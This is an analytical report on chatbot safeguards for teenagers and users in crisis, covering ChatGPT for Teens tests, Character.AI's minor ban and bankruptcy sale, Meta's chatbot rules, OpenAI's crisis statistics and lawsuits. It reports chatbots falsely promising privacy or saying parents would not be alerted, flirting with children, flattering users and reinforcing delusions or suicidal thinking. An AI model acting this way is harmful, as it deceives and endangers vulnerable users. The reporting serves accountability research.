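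Faster alerts are possible, at least for services with far fewer users than ChatGPT. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that when it tested mental-health apps for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. ChatGPT should at least tell users the truth about its alerts. In one conversation on a linked account, it told a tester that it wouldn't contact parents, even though alerts were switched on.

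### Can ChatGPT identify a child using an adult account?

Testers also posed as young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, mentioning middle school, puberty and locker combinations. Some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age, but OpenAI didn't move any of the accounts to the teenage version.

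OpenAI told Fried that age prediction can take up to two weeks and deliberately relies on several signals, not just what a user says. The test ended after half that time, so it can't show that OpenAI would never have moved the accounts. A single statement can also be misleading, because an adult might be joking or asking a question on a child's behalf.

But OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that people who "state their age is between 13 and 17" go into ChatGPT for Teens automatically. The company probably meant the age a person gives when signing up, but a parent could easily think that a teenager only had to tell ChatGPT their age.

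According to Fried, OpenAI says users get some extra protection while it works out their age, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. The testers saw no sign of added safeguards. Even if some were active, two weeks is a long time for a child in crisis to wait for the full protections, and ChatGPT's replies could lead a parent to believe those protections are already on.

### How far to trust the results

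The researchers used the same prompts in both rounds, which makes their comparison stronger than most outside tests. But it can't show that ChatGPT for Teens caused every change. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and late September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

The testers followed scripts and worked from accounts based in the San Francisco area. Real teenagers may write less directly, change the subject or stop replying. Many prompts belonged to the same line of conversation, and the accounts had memory switched on, so earlier exchanges could affect later replies. The 201 crisis prompts are therefore weaker evidence than 201 conversations with different teenagers would be.

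The researchers didn't measure how often different testers gave the same reply the same score. This matters little for scoring whether ChatGPT named a hotline, but much more for scoring whether it sounded too much like a friend.

Common Sense Media is a campaign group, so it gains attention by finding that a popular product is unsafe. It also takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies, ABC News reported, which could make it more lenient. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses that it is partly funded by the makers of some products it tests, and says it keeps full control over its results. Common Sense Media had also advised OpenAI on the parental controls, and Torney called them "a good starting point" in OpenAI's launch announcement. OpenAI saw a draft of the assessment and could suggest factual corrections, but had no say over the findings.

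The researchers rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the protections work. Under their method, one severe and reasonably frequent failure decides the rating, however well a product does elsewhere. That makes sense when a failure could lead to a death. But teenagers who can't use ChatGPT may turn to something worse, such as the companion chatbots that did so badly in Liao and colleagues' tests.

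OpenAI also disputes the findings on crisis referrals, telling Fried that its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the period. Both findings could be true. If more teenagers talked about suicide in September, ChatGPT could have shown more hotlines overall while including them less often in its replies to the same prompts.

### Changes since the assessment

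By 11 October, OpenAI had released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). OpenAI has also made its help pages more informative. By 28 October, it was warning parents that alerts might not work for "up to a few hours" after linking accounts.

By 22 November, OpenAI had begun alerting parents when ChatGPT ends a conversation, or temporarily suspends a teenager's account, over a serious concern about violence. The rollout was gradual, so some families didn't have these alerts yet. Previously, parents got an alert about violence only if OpenAI banned the teenager's account, so the new alerts can warn them sooner. The alerts don't address the missing hotlines and safety questions.

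OpenAI also changed what its help page says about privacy. On 1 August, the page told parents that OpenAI didn't use linked teenagers' conversations to improve its models unless someone turned that setting on. By late October, it listed the setting as on by default. OpenAI may have been correcting the page, since a picture in its September 2025 announcement already showed the setting switched on. Either way, parents who relied on the August page may have left the setting alone, believing it was off.

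## What became of Character.AI's and Meta's promises about minors and chatbot characters?

Character.AI went further than its early promises to minors when it stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters in November 2025. But the limits were voluntary, and the company is now bankrupt, so a new owner may soon decide whether to keep them. Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to flirt with children, and the public learned of those rules from reporters.

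### From filters to a ban

Character.AI's first measures, in October 2024, mostly dealt with what users and characters wrote. TechRadar reported that the company would respond to suicide-related keywords with a pop-up pointing to a crisis line, and would focus its content filters particularly on users under 18.

In December 2024, after a second lawsuit, Character.AI said it had developed a separate model for teenagers within the past month. The company wanted to steer the model away from "sensitive or suggestive content", according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). It also announced disclaimers reminding users that characters weren't real people, a notice after an hour on the platform, and parental controls. The controls arrived in March 2025 and were meant to show parents how long a teenager spent on the platform and which characters they liked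 best, but this information wouldn't reveal what a character had said.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and introduce a new age-checking system (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online-safety regulator, says the ban took effect on 25 November and also lists a two-hour daily limit for teenagers, who kept access to other parts of the service.

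The company said it was responding to news reports and to questions from regulators, including some about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). This was a significant concession because most of the earlier measures were content controls. A filter can remove a sexual reply, but it can't do much for a 14-year-old who has come to prefer a character to their friends. The hourly notice was aimed at this problem, but it is easy to dismiss. By 2026, the average user was spending two hours a day on the platform.

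SiliconANGLE put under-18s at about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users, so the company stood to lose many users from the ban. It called the ban more conservative than what many of its peers were doing, and it had a point, since OpenAI still lets teenagers hold open-ended conversations with ChatGPT, with extra rules and filters.

Critics doubted that the ban would solve the problem. One told Bloomberg Law that Character.AI should have launched with age limits, and that the ban gave the company no new incentive to design its products differently for adults, who can also be manipulated (*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*).

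### What outsiders found on the platform

Two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested a character that posed as a therapist. The character told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." State attorneys general cited the exchange in a court filing, as Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

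The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office described a similar answer. When asked whether conversations were private, a character said it wouldn't share anything without the user's explicit permission. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company's privacy policy was "ambiguous" and suggested that it could sell at least some chat histories. A language model generated these assurances in the role of a confidant, and no one at Character.AI wrote them. But a user has little reason to distinguish a character's promise from the company's, and a disclaimer that everything is fiction doesn't help much when the question is about the user's own data.

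The attorneys general also allege that the characters exposed young users to sexualised and violent conduct, encouraged them to take illegal drugs and commit crimes, and helped them hide content from their parents, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

The strongest evidence from after the ban is the mid-2026 test by Liao and colleagues, in which Character.AI's characters did worse than every other chatbot tested. The characters' replies show what a teenager who gets past the age checks may find, but the test didn't cover the checks themselves, so it can't show how many minors still reach the characters.

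None of these findings comes from a comparison of the platform before and after a particular safeguard, like the one the Youth AI Safety Institute made for ChatGPT for Teens, so they can't show, for example, how much the teenage model helped between December 2024 and the ban.

### How the families' lawsuits ended

Character.AI settled five lawsuits in January 2026, including Garcia's, according to Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026). Finalising settlements took much longer. By late July, the company and Google had signed agreements with minors in Colorado who alleged psychological harm, but judges had not yet approved them, which is often required when a party is a child (MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026)). The court dismissed Garcia's case in October.

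A settlement binds only the people and companies that sign it, so these didn't turn Character.AI's public promises into duties owed to other users.

Kentucky sued Character.AI in 2026 over alleged harm to minors, and the case may yet lead to a court ruling on the company's safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. The state also alleges that the company used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this, Jones writes.

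### What bankruptcy did to the promises

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. Character Technologies said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, The News International reported in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

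It had 12 million monthly users by then, Smalley reports, down from about 20 million a year earlier. If both figures count users the same way, the ban probably explains only part of the fall, since ten per cent of 20 million is 2 million people, a quarter of the 8 million who left. The true share could be larger, because some minors had presumably registered as adults, and the new age checks may have driven away them and some actual adults.

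Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia warned the court that Character.AI's limits on minors were incomplete and not compulsory, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's release *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The release gives no figure for how many minors were getting around the limits, but whatever the number, a new owner could keep the age checks and still let teenagers back in.

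A buyer could have a financial reason to win teenagers back. The winning bidder offered $24.7 million in cash for the app and the business around it. At the current rate, the business would lose that much in about three months, so the new owner will have to cut costs or find more revenue, and teenagers are an obvious group to pursue. But dozens of attorneys general are watching, and the legal risk may be a better safeguard than anything in the sale documents.

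Character.AI's template sale contract included none of the nine conditions that the attorneys general had set for handling user data, as Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. On 16 November, the company signed a contract with an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. That contract did contain statements by Character.AI about users' consent, age checks and minors, but they lapse when the sale closes. The buyer committed to no privacy or safety rules after that, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

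The contract also required a court order that would transfer users' chats without asking for their consent again and protect the buyer from claims over past conversations. The order could not impose any obligation on the buyer that it hadn't accepted, so the judge could make the ban on teenage chat binding only with the buyer's agreement or by risking the sale.

### What the court's privacy monitor can protect

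The Justice Department's bankruptcy office and the attorneys general asked the court to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises a bankruptcy judge on the sale of personal data. Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

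The court later ordered the ombudsman's appointment. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, announced it on 18 November and called the ombudsman an "independent watchdog" (Nguyen 2026, in *Keeping Kids Safe*). The Justice Department's office chose Lucy Thomson, a data-privacy expert. She reviews any proposed sale that involves accounts, chats, sensitive personal information, the company's AI assets or the running of the platform. Before any sale, she must report privacy problems to the court and propose protections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), which relays a statement by North Carolina's attorney general.

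Thomson could recommend, for example, that the court exclude some chats from the sale or make the buyer ask users for consent. But she can only advise, while the judge can restrict or block the sale of user data. Her task is to assess how a sale would affect privacy, and Oregon's description gives her no role in supervising the new owner afterwards. If the buyer reopened chat to 15-year-olds next spring, it would be up to regulators and the courts to stop it.

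Data that the company has already used is harder to protect. According to its documentation, Character.AI trains its models on users' interactions. Jones argues that deleting minors' chats wouldn't necessarily remove what the models learned from them, and that people can sometimes recover personal information from a trained model. On 20 November, the attorneys general asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale.

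They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had ordered companies to destroy models. In 2022, for example, the weight-loss company WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy any models built with personal information collected from children under 13 through the Kurbo programme. Those orders show that the remedy is possible, but they came from a consumer-protection agency. A bankruptcy judge also has to consider creditors, who would probably get much less for a chatbot company without its models.

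### Where the sale stands

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid worth more than $32 million, up from an opening offer of $10 million. The bid included $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a separate $20 million licence to some of Character.AI's technology, but not to the app or users' chat histories. Both deals still need Judge Shannon's approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them around the end of the month.

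Forty-two attorneys general now object to the sale. According to the North Carolina statement, the data include the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to children. The statement also says that Smirks and Pangs was formed the day before Character.AI selected it. The News International identifies the company's backer as an investment fund called Octave Fund I. The company is only a few weeks old, so it has no record on child safety.

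Character.AI denies that it is selling chats to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it said that the data would move so that users could keep their accounts, characters and conversations. That purpose is reasonable, since many adult users would be upset to lose years of chats. The company also said that it would not transfer any under-18 accounts or their associated data to the buyer.

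This promise is much more specific than most, and the court can check it before the sale closes, but it has two gaps. Children who registered as adults will be transferred with the adults unless the age checks have caught them. And leaving out existing teenage accounts doesn't stop a new owner from letting teenagers open new ones. The only assurance in the announcement on that point is the buyer's commitment to "maintaining the high safety and privacy standards that Character.ai has upheld", without specifying a standard or mentioning the ban.

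### Meta's internal rules

Character.AI could at least argue that harmful conversations happened despite its rules. That argument was harder for Meta to make because its policies had allowed its AI characters to have romantic conversations with children, according to internal documents that Reuters reported on in August 2025, as described in Cryptopolitan's *State AGs warn OpenAI over child safety concerns with ChatGPT* (2025). The attorneys general of California and 44 other jurisdictions then wrote to about a dozen AI companies, citing Meta documents that permitted chatbots to flirt with children as young as eight, according to BABL AI's *California AG to AI Industry*.

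Under these rules, a chatbot that flirted with a child could have been working as intended. Normally, such behavior would probably mean that its training or filters had failed. An auditor who tested Meta's chatbots only against the company's own policy might therefore have passed conversations that would horrify most parents.

Wang and colleagues' scoring had a similar limitation. They relied on public evidence when they gave Meta its point for protecting children, and that evidence would not have included a private rulebook.

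The attorneys general told the companies, "Don't hurt kids. That is an easy bright line." In a later letter to 13 companies, including Meta and Character Technologies, attorneys general asked for robust safety testing, clear warnings and recall procedures, according to the State of Connecticut. A recall procedure would commit a company in advance to withdrawing a dangerous chatbot, the way OpenAI withdrew its flattering model in April 2025. But a letter from an attorney general doesn't oblige a company to do anything.

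Character.AI's ban was easier for the public to check than Meta's rules. The ban had a set date, and any parent could see the next day whether a teenager's chats still opened. Parents had no similar way to find out what Meta allowed its characters to say to their children.

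## How much do the companies' own figures prove?

OpenAI's figures are fairly good evidence that ChatGPT's replies to people in crisis improved during 2025. They are much weaker evidence of how often ChatGPT still fails, and they don't cover what happened to the people who received those replies. Anthropic and Google have disclosed less.

### What OpenAI measured in October 2025

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week and how much a 3 October model update had improved the chatbot's replies to them. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even a tiny share is a lot of people.

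| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Number of people, out of 800 million | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Fall in substandard replies in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Automated score on hard cases, August model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated score on hard cases, October model | 92% | 91% | 97% |
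| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The shares of users come from real conversations. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the signs of each kind of crisis and good and bad replies, and its system flagged conversations that seemed to match. The suicide figure counts people whose conversations contained explicit signs of possible planning or intent. It leaves out people who only hinted, although OpenAI included hints when it estimated that 0.05% of messages point to suicidal thoughts or intent. Adding the three shares would count some people more than once, because one person can show several kinds of risk.

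OpenAI measured the fall in substandard replies by comparing the October model with the version of GPT-5 it had released on 15 August. It counted every reply that didn't fully meet its own standard but, as with its sycophancy figures, gave no starting rate. If 20% of replies to suicidal users fell short before the update, 1.2 million people who each get one reply a week would still receive 84,000 substandard replies a week after it. If 2% fell short, they would receive 8,400.

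Another model produced the automated scores by grading more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies from the new model and its predecessors.

### Why rare crises are hard to count

Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 1.2 million people at risk of suicide and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These rates are illustrative, because OpenAI's post doesn't give the real ones. The detector finds 1.08 million people at risk and misses 120,000. It also wrongly flags about 8 million of the other 798.8 million users, so only about 12% of its flags are right. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the others instead, there are about 800,000 false alarms and about 57% of its flags are right.

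If a share *p* of users is at risk, and the detector catches a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is very small, this result depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, *f*.

A false alarm does little damage if it only adds a hotline number to a reply or moves the conversation to a more careful model, but much more if it sends a message to a relative. Human reviewers can catch such mistakes, but the first detector would produce about nine million flags a week. Checking each flag for two minutes would require about 7,500 full-time reviewers.

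False alarms also make it hard to estimate how many people are in danger. In the first example, the detector flags 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true share. An analyst can subtract the expected false alarms, but the result depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. If the real rate is 1%, an analyst who assumes 0.9% will estimate that 2.1 million people are at risk, while one who assumes 1.1% will estimate about 300,000.

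OpenAI called its figures initial estimates and warned that small differences in measurement could change them significantly. Its real detector may be far better than this invented one, but outsiders can't put a sensible range around 0.15% without knowing the detector's error rates.

The figure also can't show whether ChatGPT makes people suicidal. Many of these users would have had the same thoughts without it, and some may have turned to ChatGPT because of them. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to follow people over time or compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots.

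### What the 91% score means

OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to draw bad replies. As the company acknowledges, the October model's 9% failure rate on suicide and self-harm therefore doesn't represent ordinary use, where the rate is probably much lower.

Choosing hard cases can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two models each fail in one conversation out of ten, but in different conversations. A test built only from the first model's failures will make the second look far better, even though the two are equally safe. OpenAI built its new tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so some of the jump from 27% to 92% on psychosis and mania may come from how it chose the cases. That choice can't easily explain the fall in substandard replies in real use, so that fall is the stronger evidence of progress, even without a starting rate.

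OpenAI published a second set of scores on the same day, and they show a smaller gain on suicide and self-harm. In the announcement, the failure rate falls from 23% to 9%, a cut of about 61%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a fall from 12.6% to 6.7% for conversations about the intent to self-harm (a 47% cut) and from 19.5% to 11.0% for conversations about self-harm instructions (a 44% cut). The two sets of scores may measure different things, because the addendum tests only whether a reply contains something OpenAI's policies forbid, while the announcement refers to "desired behaviors".

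A reply can also contain nothing forbidden and still fail to help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources. A single score may not show which of these steps went wrong.

OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about what a good reply was. When two of them judged the same reply, they reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI described as "fair" agreement. These percentages aren't comparable to the 0.77 that Bentley and colleagues reported for their clinicians, because that score is on a scale where zero means agreement by chance. If clinicians call half of all replies undesirable, they will agree 50% of the time by chance, and 77% agreement becomes only 0.54 on that scale.

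The scores still have some value despite this disagreement, since crisis care involves real differences of judgement. But the 91% figure measures agreement with OpenAI's rules, and another competent group of clinicians might have written different ones. OpenAI asked outside experts to review its definitions, which makes them more credible. However, some clinicians in the network it set up also wrote ideal replies or rated the models' answers, so the network wasn't fully independent of the standard.

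OpenAI's own examples of good replies are debatable. In one, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model encourages them to value human company, then asks why conversations with it feel easier or better. The question might help the user understand their loneliness, but it also gives them a reason to keep talking to the chatbot, so a clinician worried about dependence might not consider the reply a good one.

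None of the figures covers whether a user later called the hotline, spoke to a friend or came to harm, so a reply that meets the standard is only a proxy for the user being safer. OpenAI would struggle to find out what happened to users without following vulnerable people beyond the app, and there are good privacy reasons not to do that casually.

### Altman's claim and the plan for an adult mode

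On 14 October 2025, thirteen days before OpenAI published its figures, Altman wrote on X that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues", according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). He said ChatGPT could therefore have more personality and fewer restrictions. In the post, as quoted by the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, he also said it would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December.

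In August, Altman had told a podcast he was proud of OpenAI for resisting temptations such as a "sex bot avatar", though he admitted the company was sometimes tempted, Fortune (2025) reported. When critics attacked the October plan, he replied that erotica was just one example of giving adults more freedom and that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world", according to Fortune (2025).

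Age checks might keep teenagers out, but they don't help an adult who becomes attached to a chatbot or loses touch with reality. In the California petition, most of the people who died were adults.

Steven Adler, who worked on product safety at OpenAI from 2020 to 2024, challenged Altman in a New York Times essay. His team had banned erotic uses of OpenAI's models after seeing signs of emotional dependence, according to Fight the New Drug, an anti-pornography group. Adler wrote that if OpenAI had strong reasons to believe it was ready to bring erotica back, "it should show its work". According to the newsletter Deepfake Watch, he also objected that OpenAI had published its figures on suicidal planning and psychosis without comparing them with earlier months.

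Adler was right to ask for a trend, although it might be harder to interpret than he suggests. Rare crises are hard to measure, though he calls mental-health harms "visible and measurable" in *Moral hazard*, DT Next's reprint of the essay. A rising share could mean that more users were in danger, that more of them confided in ChatGPT or that OpenAI had improved its detector. OpenAI would need to apply the same detector to conversations from both periods. Even a steady fall would not show whether ChatGPT had helped anyone.

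The October figures support a narrower claim than Altman's. ChatGPT's replies to people in distress had improved, but OpenAI had no published evidence that the harm to those people had fallen too.

OpenAI missed its December date for launching adult mode and later postponed the feature again, saying that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. In March 2026, it shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to a Financial Times report recounted in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The feature still had no launch date in early September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

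OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). That is close to what Adler had asked for. The plan also suggests that OpenAI didn't have enough evidence about these effects when Altman announced the feature, though the investors' objections may have mattered just as much.

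### A worse score and a release anyway

In August 2026, OpenAI released new default models for ChatGPT even though one of its own tests showed that they handled self-harm less safely. It disclosed this result in the models' system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026).

The card reports two kinds of test. In one, the model gives the last reply in a fixed conversation. In the other, a simulated user keeps responding to whatever the model says, and OpenAI reports the percentage of all the model's replies that follow its policies. The table gives the self-harm scores for both.

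| Model | Fixed conversations | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 87.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 93.4% | 90.1% |

The fixed test showed almost no change between June and August. With simulated users, the share of bad replies tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. At that rate, a conversation with 20 replies would contain about two bad ones on average, up from fewer than one. OpenAI called the change statistically significant. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 91.1%, also well below the June model.

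OpenAI said that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies during online experiments with real users. It promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why the two kinds of evidence conflicted. It had also run the tests without ChatGPT's extra safeguards, and the August model still did better than the May one. These are reasonable points in favour of the release.

But an online experiment can easily miss a change in something so rare. Suppose OpenAI compares a million messages to each model. At the rate it estimated in October 2025, about 500 would contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the old model answered 1% of those badly, there would be five bad replies, and a 50% increase would add only two or three. OpenAI has enough users to run much larger experiments, but the card doesn't give this one's size or results.

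In 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over worrying behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. The August release doesn't clearly break that promise, because the promise set no threshold for a self-harm score. The online evidence was also more relevant this time, because OpenAI looked for bad replies as well as what users liked. Still, OpenAI again launched after getting a warning from one source and reassurance from real use.

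It deserves credit for publishing the worse score. Without the card, nobody outside the company would have known there was a decision to question.

### What the companies publish now

OpenAI kept its October 2025 promise to test future models for emotional reliance and for mental-health emergencies other than suicide. It reported that its safety review for GPT-5.1 the following month included both tests. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, complained that the GPT-5.1 document gave "vanishingly little detail" about what such tests contained.

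OpenAI has since become more open about its testing. The August 2026 card included its first separate scores for under-18s. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on self-harm, at 98.7%, and lowest on eating disorders, at 80.8%, up from 63.5% for the June model. The high self-harm score does not contradict the Youth AI Safety Institute's finding of missing referrals, because OpenAI checked responses for forbidden content, while the institute checked whether they offered help.

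In September, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a test that outside researchers can run on rival models. This lets them hold every model to the same standard, though OpenAI shaped that standard. OpenAI developed the test with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts, according to its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), and it covers everyday stress and relationships as well as emergencies. The system card for OpenAI's October update and the company's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both have sections on MentalHealthBench and on the simulated-user tests.

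Long-term trends are still hard to follow. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reported that the model did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation. But the August version of Sol had got worse on self-harm, so doing better than Sol wouldn't by itself show that Astra had returned to the earlier level. OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, its general health test, because it had set up the evaluation wrongly, and recorded the correction in a dated change log.

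OpenAI doesn't appear to have repeated its estimates of how many users are in crisis. Its May 2026 update on sensitive conversations gave relative improvements but no new percentages of users, and the safety results in the August card are test scores. ChatGPT now has more than one billion weekly users, so the earlier estimate of 0.15%, which is over a year old, would mean more than 1.5 million people.

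Some newer information about real users has come through Transluce, which received anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic for its August 2026 evaluation and released a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Google gave Transluce special access for testing, but Transluce doesn't list Google as a source of usage data.

| Company | Test results | Information about real users |
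|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Self-harm, mental-health and emotional-reliance scores in system cards; an open benchmark | Weekly shares in October 2025; anonymised data for Transluce |
| Anthropic | Scores for Claude on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy, published in December 2025 | Anonymised data for Transluce; account bans every six months, but no count of crisis banners |
| Google | None in its April 2026 announcement of crisis features | No usage data listed by Transluce |

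Transluce also tested models from Meta and from SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, but does not list either among the companies that gave it data or special access.

Transluce's results support the companies' broad claim of progress. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model. The range for the older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 was 69% to 82%. Transluce could test the older models only through developer interfaces, so they may have behaved differently in the apps people used.

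The evaluation gives less support to the idea that safeguards in the apps make up for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI stresses that it tests its models without those safeguards. But when Transluce compared chatbot apps with the developer versions, it found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from their banners showing crisis resources.

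## What can incident reports and lawsuits show about whether a promise was kept?

Incident reports show what happened to particular people, which the companies' own figures leave out. One well-documented case can prove that a safeguard failed. But in most of the best-known cases, the harm happened before OpenAI made its changes in autumn 2025, so these cases can't show whether the changes worked.

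### Where incident reports come from

Lawsuits usually give the most detail, because users and families can often open the account and copy the conversations. Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ and then encouraged him to attempt suicide. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) reproduces dated messages from several weeks, so readers can follow how the conversations changed. But his lawyers chose the messages that appear in the complaint. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy warned readers in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) that the plaintiffs' petition was "a partisan presentation".

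The Lines complaint has two slips, though neither makes the chat messages less authentic. His lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing an update it released on 24 April 2025, almost four weeks after Lines's suicide attempt. The earlier version may have had the same fault, but the admission doesn't show that it did. The complaint also refers to a "fatal injury", though Lines survived, so the lawyers probably reused text from a suit over a death.

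A company's legal answer can supply missing context, but the company, like the plaintiffs, chooses which evidence to present. In the Raine case, OpenAI said ChatGPT had referred the user to help more than 100 times, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. The public could see the family's worst examples and OpenAI's referral count, but not the full conversations that would show how the referrals related to those examples.

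Journalists can report cases that never reach a court. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) tells the story of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, best friend and therapist didn't know she was suicidal. The friend later searched Rottenberg's laptop and found months of conversations with a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. Rottenberg's parents decided not to sue, but her mother gave NPR the whole record, nearly 1,800 pages. A reporter with a full record can check the context of a damaging quotation. But reporters mostly hear about a case when someone finds the chats and is willing to talk.

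Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission can describe harm too mild to interest a lawyer or a newspaper. Consumers write them themselves, and the agency doesn't verify each one before recording it. The AI Incident Database makes known cases easier to find, but it relies heavily on news coverage, so it misses many that reporters never heard about.

Psychiatrists who publish case reports have usually examined the patient and can describe earlier illness, medication and sleep. But they may not have seen the full chats, and their definitions of "AI psychosis" vary. Nielsen and Osler criticise a 2025 definition covering any psychiatric symptoms that begin or get worse after heavy chatbot use. Under that definition, an anxious person who started sleeping badly could count as a case without losing contact with reality.

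Researchers who study chat logs can apply one set of definitions to whole conversations. But Moore and colleagues used chats from people who had already reported harm, so they couldn't estimate how common such harm is. Transluce's anonymised data don't have that problem, but researchers can't easily match the chats to what later happened to the users.

### Did the harm come after the promise?

An incident is evidence of whether a promise was kept only if the harm came after the promise took effect and involved the product it covers. A suit filed in 2026 may be about a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The table applies this test to OpenAI's autumn 2025 changes, mainly the parental controls of 29 September and the model update of 3 October.

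| Person | Date of harm | Product | Does the case test the autumn 2025 changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie Rottenberg, 29 | February 2025 | ChatGPT | No, too early |
| Michael Lines, 34 | 28 March 2025 | GPT-4o | No, too early |
| Adam Raine, 16 | April 2025 | GPT-4o | No, too early |
| Sam Nelson, 19 | 31 May 2025 | GPT-4o | No, too early |
| Suzanne Adams, 83, and Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56 | August 2025 | ChatGPT | No, too early |
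| Alice Carrier, 24 | 2025 | GPT-4o | Unclear without the month |
| Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting | 10 February 2026 | ChatGPT | Mostly not: OpenAI made the disputed decision in June 2025 |
| A woman with epilepsy | 2026 | ChatGPT | No: the dispute is about medical advice |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | April 2026 | ChatGPT, model not named | Yes |
| Mariah Hill and Garrett Works | Not given in their lawyers' announcement | ChatGPT | Unclear |

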